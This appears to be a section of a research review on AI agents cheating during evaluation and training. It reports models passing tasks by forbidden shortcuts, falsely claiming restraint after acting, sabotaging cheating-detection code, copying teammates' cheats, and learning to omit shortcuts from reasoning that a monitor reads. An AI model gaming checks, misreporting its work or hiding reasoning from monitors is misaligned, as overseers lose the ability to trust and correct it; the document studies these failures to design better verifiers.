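The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These rates aren't comparable with ImpossibleBench's, partly because Gray Swan's scenarios differ and its definition of cheating is broader. That definition includes an agent that freed disk space by deleting a file another team was still using, which would count as carelessness or overreach in many other tests.

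Cheating rates have been much higher on cybersecurity tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 episodes. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, so the average pass rate was 41.5% but the genuine success rate was 26.1%. Training on these verdicts would have rewarded cheating in more than a third of passing episodes.

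Telling models not to cheat, and warning them that cheating would mean automatic failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest wording, and four cheated more with the warnings than without them. Such instructions are therefore a useful addition to a verifier that detects cheating, but a poor substitute for one.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. It counts an action as cheating if the agent leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An automated monitor labels the episodes, and AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the test cheated, and when asked afterwards, they described the cheating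 as wrong less than half the time. An agent's own account of how it passed is therefore weak evidence when a verdict is disputed.

### Stopping at the right moment

An agent that never cheats can still fail to stop when it should. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair use the same simulated environment, but one has a single change that makes the requested action wrong or unjustified, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records. The agent should complete the unchanged task, but refuse or ask for clarification in the changed one.

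An agent gets credit for a pair only if it correctly does the task it should do and holds back on the one it should not, so always acting and always refusing both score 0%. Acting at random can't score above 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back correctly on 59.1% of those they should not have done.

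Of the two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at acting (90.5%) than at holding back (65.4%), while Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that held back correctly more often (79.0%) than it acted correctly (76.5%). A benchmark that measured only completed tasks would have ranked Claude Opus 4.7 well below Gemini 3 Flash, which completed 91.7% but held back in only 43.6% of the cases where it should have.

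The runs on altered tasks fell into four types:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Went ahead without objecting | 19.7% |
| Held back but did not clearly refuse or ask | 17.8% |
| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

A state check alone would not distinguish a clear refusal from a silent stop, and a judge that read only the final reply would accept agents that acted and then claimed they hadn't. Liu and colleagues therefore require the state check and the judge to agree on tasks that require a change, which caught 98 of the 115 false claims of restraint. The other 17 were on tasks that only asked for information, where there was no action to check.

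In 74% of the failures that arose partway through a task, the agent had already seen the warning sign in a tool's output and went ahead anyway. Several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. For tasks like this, the verifier has to check the order of events, because a correct report at the end doesn't restore the cancelled flight.

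Liu and colleagues infer that current training neglects restraint, and their results are consistent with that. But they tested finished models, running each task once per model, and did not train any. Between generations, Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at holding back. Neither trend can be attributed to a scoring rule, because the companies changed too many things between versions.

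### Rewarding agents for recognising an impossible task

Training experiments can show what a reward for restraint does. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics questions, about 30% of which had no reliable answer. One example asks for the value of x² + y without ever defining y. The rewards were as follows, leaving out a separate point for correct formatting:

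| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Unanswerable question** | None exists | 0 | 0.3, or 1 with a correct explanation of what is missing |

Under this scheme, always giving up is a bad strategy. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would average 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1, or −0.4, even if it perfectly explained the problem with every unanswerable question. Giving most of the reward for the explanation also discourages vague refusals. Suppose the model would answer a question correctly half the time if it is answerable. Abstaining has the higher expected reward once the model is more than 60% sure that the question is unanswerable if it can explain the problem, or more than 83% sure if it can't.

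After training, the model recognised and explained unanswerable questions considerably better, and it kept its performance on answerable ones. On the unanswerable questions, it was competitive with much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. The model that judged explanations during training was made strict so that it would be harder to exploit. A different, stronger model judged the final results. The improvement doesn't come from the rewards alone, because the model had first practised on about 4,600 worked examples of answering and abstaining.

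If a question is answerable but too hard for the model, the scheme also gives a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. This trains the model to report faults in the question but bluff when it doesn't know the answer. To train an agent to admit its own limits too, the scheme would need to penalize giving up less than making a false claim.

OpenAI used a related approach on a larger scale for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the model on tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible, including some with broken tools, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them. In one later test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about images. The earlier o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training. The honesty also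 didn't carry over to every kind of impossible task, since GPT-5 passed 54% of one ImpossibleBench set.

The lesson about explanations also applies to letting agents flag faulty tasks. Even if a flag passes only when the task has a confirmed fault, this still rewards speculative flags on hard tasks. Suppose 10% of tasks are faulty and the agent has a 5% chance of completing a sound one. Flagging every task earns an average reward of 0.1, while attempting every task earns only about 0.045 if attempts on the faulty tasks always fail. A penalty of about 0.06 for each false flag would be enough to reverse this, and requiring the agent to identify the actual fault would remove nearly all the reward for blind flagging.

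Checking the explanation requires a record of what is wrong with the task. That record is easy to make when the task's author created the fault on purpose, as in Liu and colleagues' pairs. Mixing such altered tasks with their unchanged versions would also let the trainer track, during a run, how often the agent gives up on tasks it could do and how often it continues with tasks it should stop.

### Whether rewarded cheating spreads

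A wrong pass might teach an agent more than how to pass one kind of task. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were known to be vulnerable to cheating.

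The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to behave worse in unrelated tests, where it cooperated with malicious requests and reasoned about hiding its aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but some of the misconduct persisted in agentic tasks.

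The most informative result for task writers came from changing the instructions. When the researchers told the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable, it still learned to use them, but most of the other misconduct did not appear. The verdicts were just as wrong as before, but a pass now rewarded the model for doing something it had been told was allowed.

This complicates the advice to list forbidden methods in the instructions. If the verifier can't detect a forbidden method, training rewards the agent for disobeying each time it uses one, which may be worse than rewarding a shortcut that no rule mentioned. The best solution is a verifier that enforces the rule. Telling the agent it may cheat is only a stopgap, because it still learns the shortcut. The experiment made cheating unusually likely by teaching the model about it in advance and choosing vulnerable tasks, so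 it doesn't show how far the behavior would spread after a few accidental false passes.

Trained agents can learn to cheat from one another without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

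Seeing a cheat still encouraged agents to cheat when an AI reviewer had rejected it, and 34% of them did so. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

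Exposure to earlier messages caused this spread, whereas in Anthropic's experiment rewards changed the model itself. The two effects could combine if agents share notes or a memory during training. Even if an episode correctly failed for cheating, other agents would still see the cheat, and if any copied it and passed the verifier, training would reinforce it. Removing such episodes from the shared record looks safer than keeping them with a label.

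### Penalties on what the agent writes

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and reviewers often first learn from this reasoning that an agent knows it is taking a shortcut. Developers may be tempted to penalise the agent for such passages. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant for shortcuts accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning as well.

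The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

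If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Those not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, and those discussed openly would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have shown cheating falling by about 10% while it actually rose by 26%. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a much larger drop.

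In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This supports the explanation that the penalty caused the silence in the other run, although this is a comparison of two runs, not a repeated experiment. Other models may respond more or less strongly to such a penalty. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which could make it easier for them to learn to leave shortcuts out.

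An agent can learn to leave doubts out of its reasoning when a model judge reads that reasoning and sets the reward. The judge is more likely to fail an agent that writes "I could not confirm the cancellation" before claiming success than one that omits the doubt. The judge should therefore see the agent's actions, its final reply and the state of the environment, but not its private reasoning. A separate monitor can read the reasoning and send suspicious episodes for re-grading. A re-grade should change a pass to a fail only on the basis of what the agent did. Otherwise, the agent will gradually learn to stop writing down what it knows.
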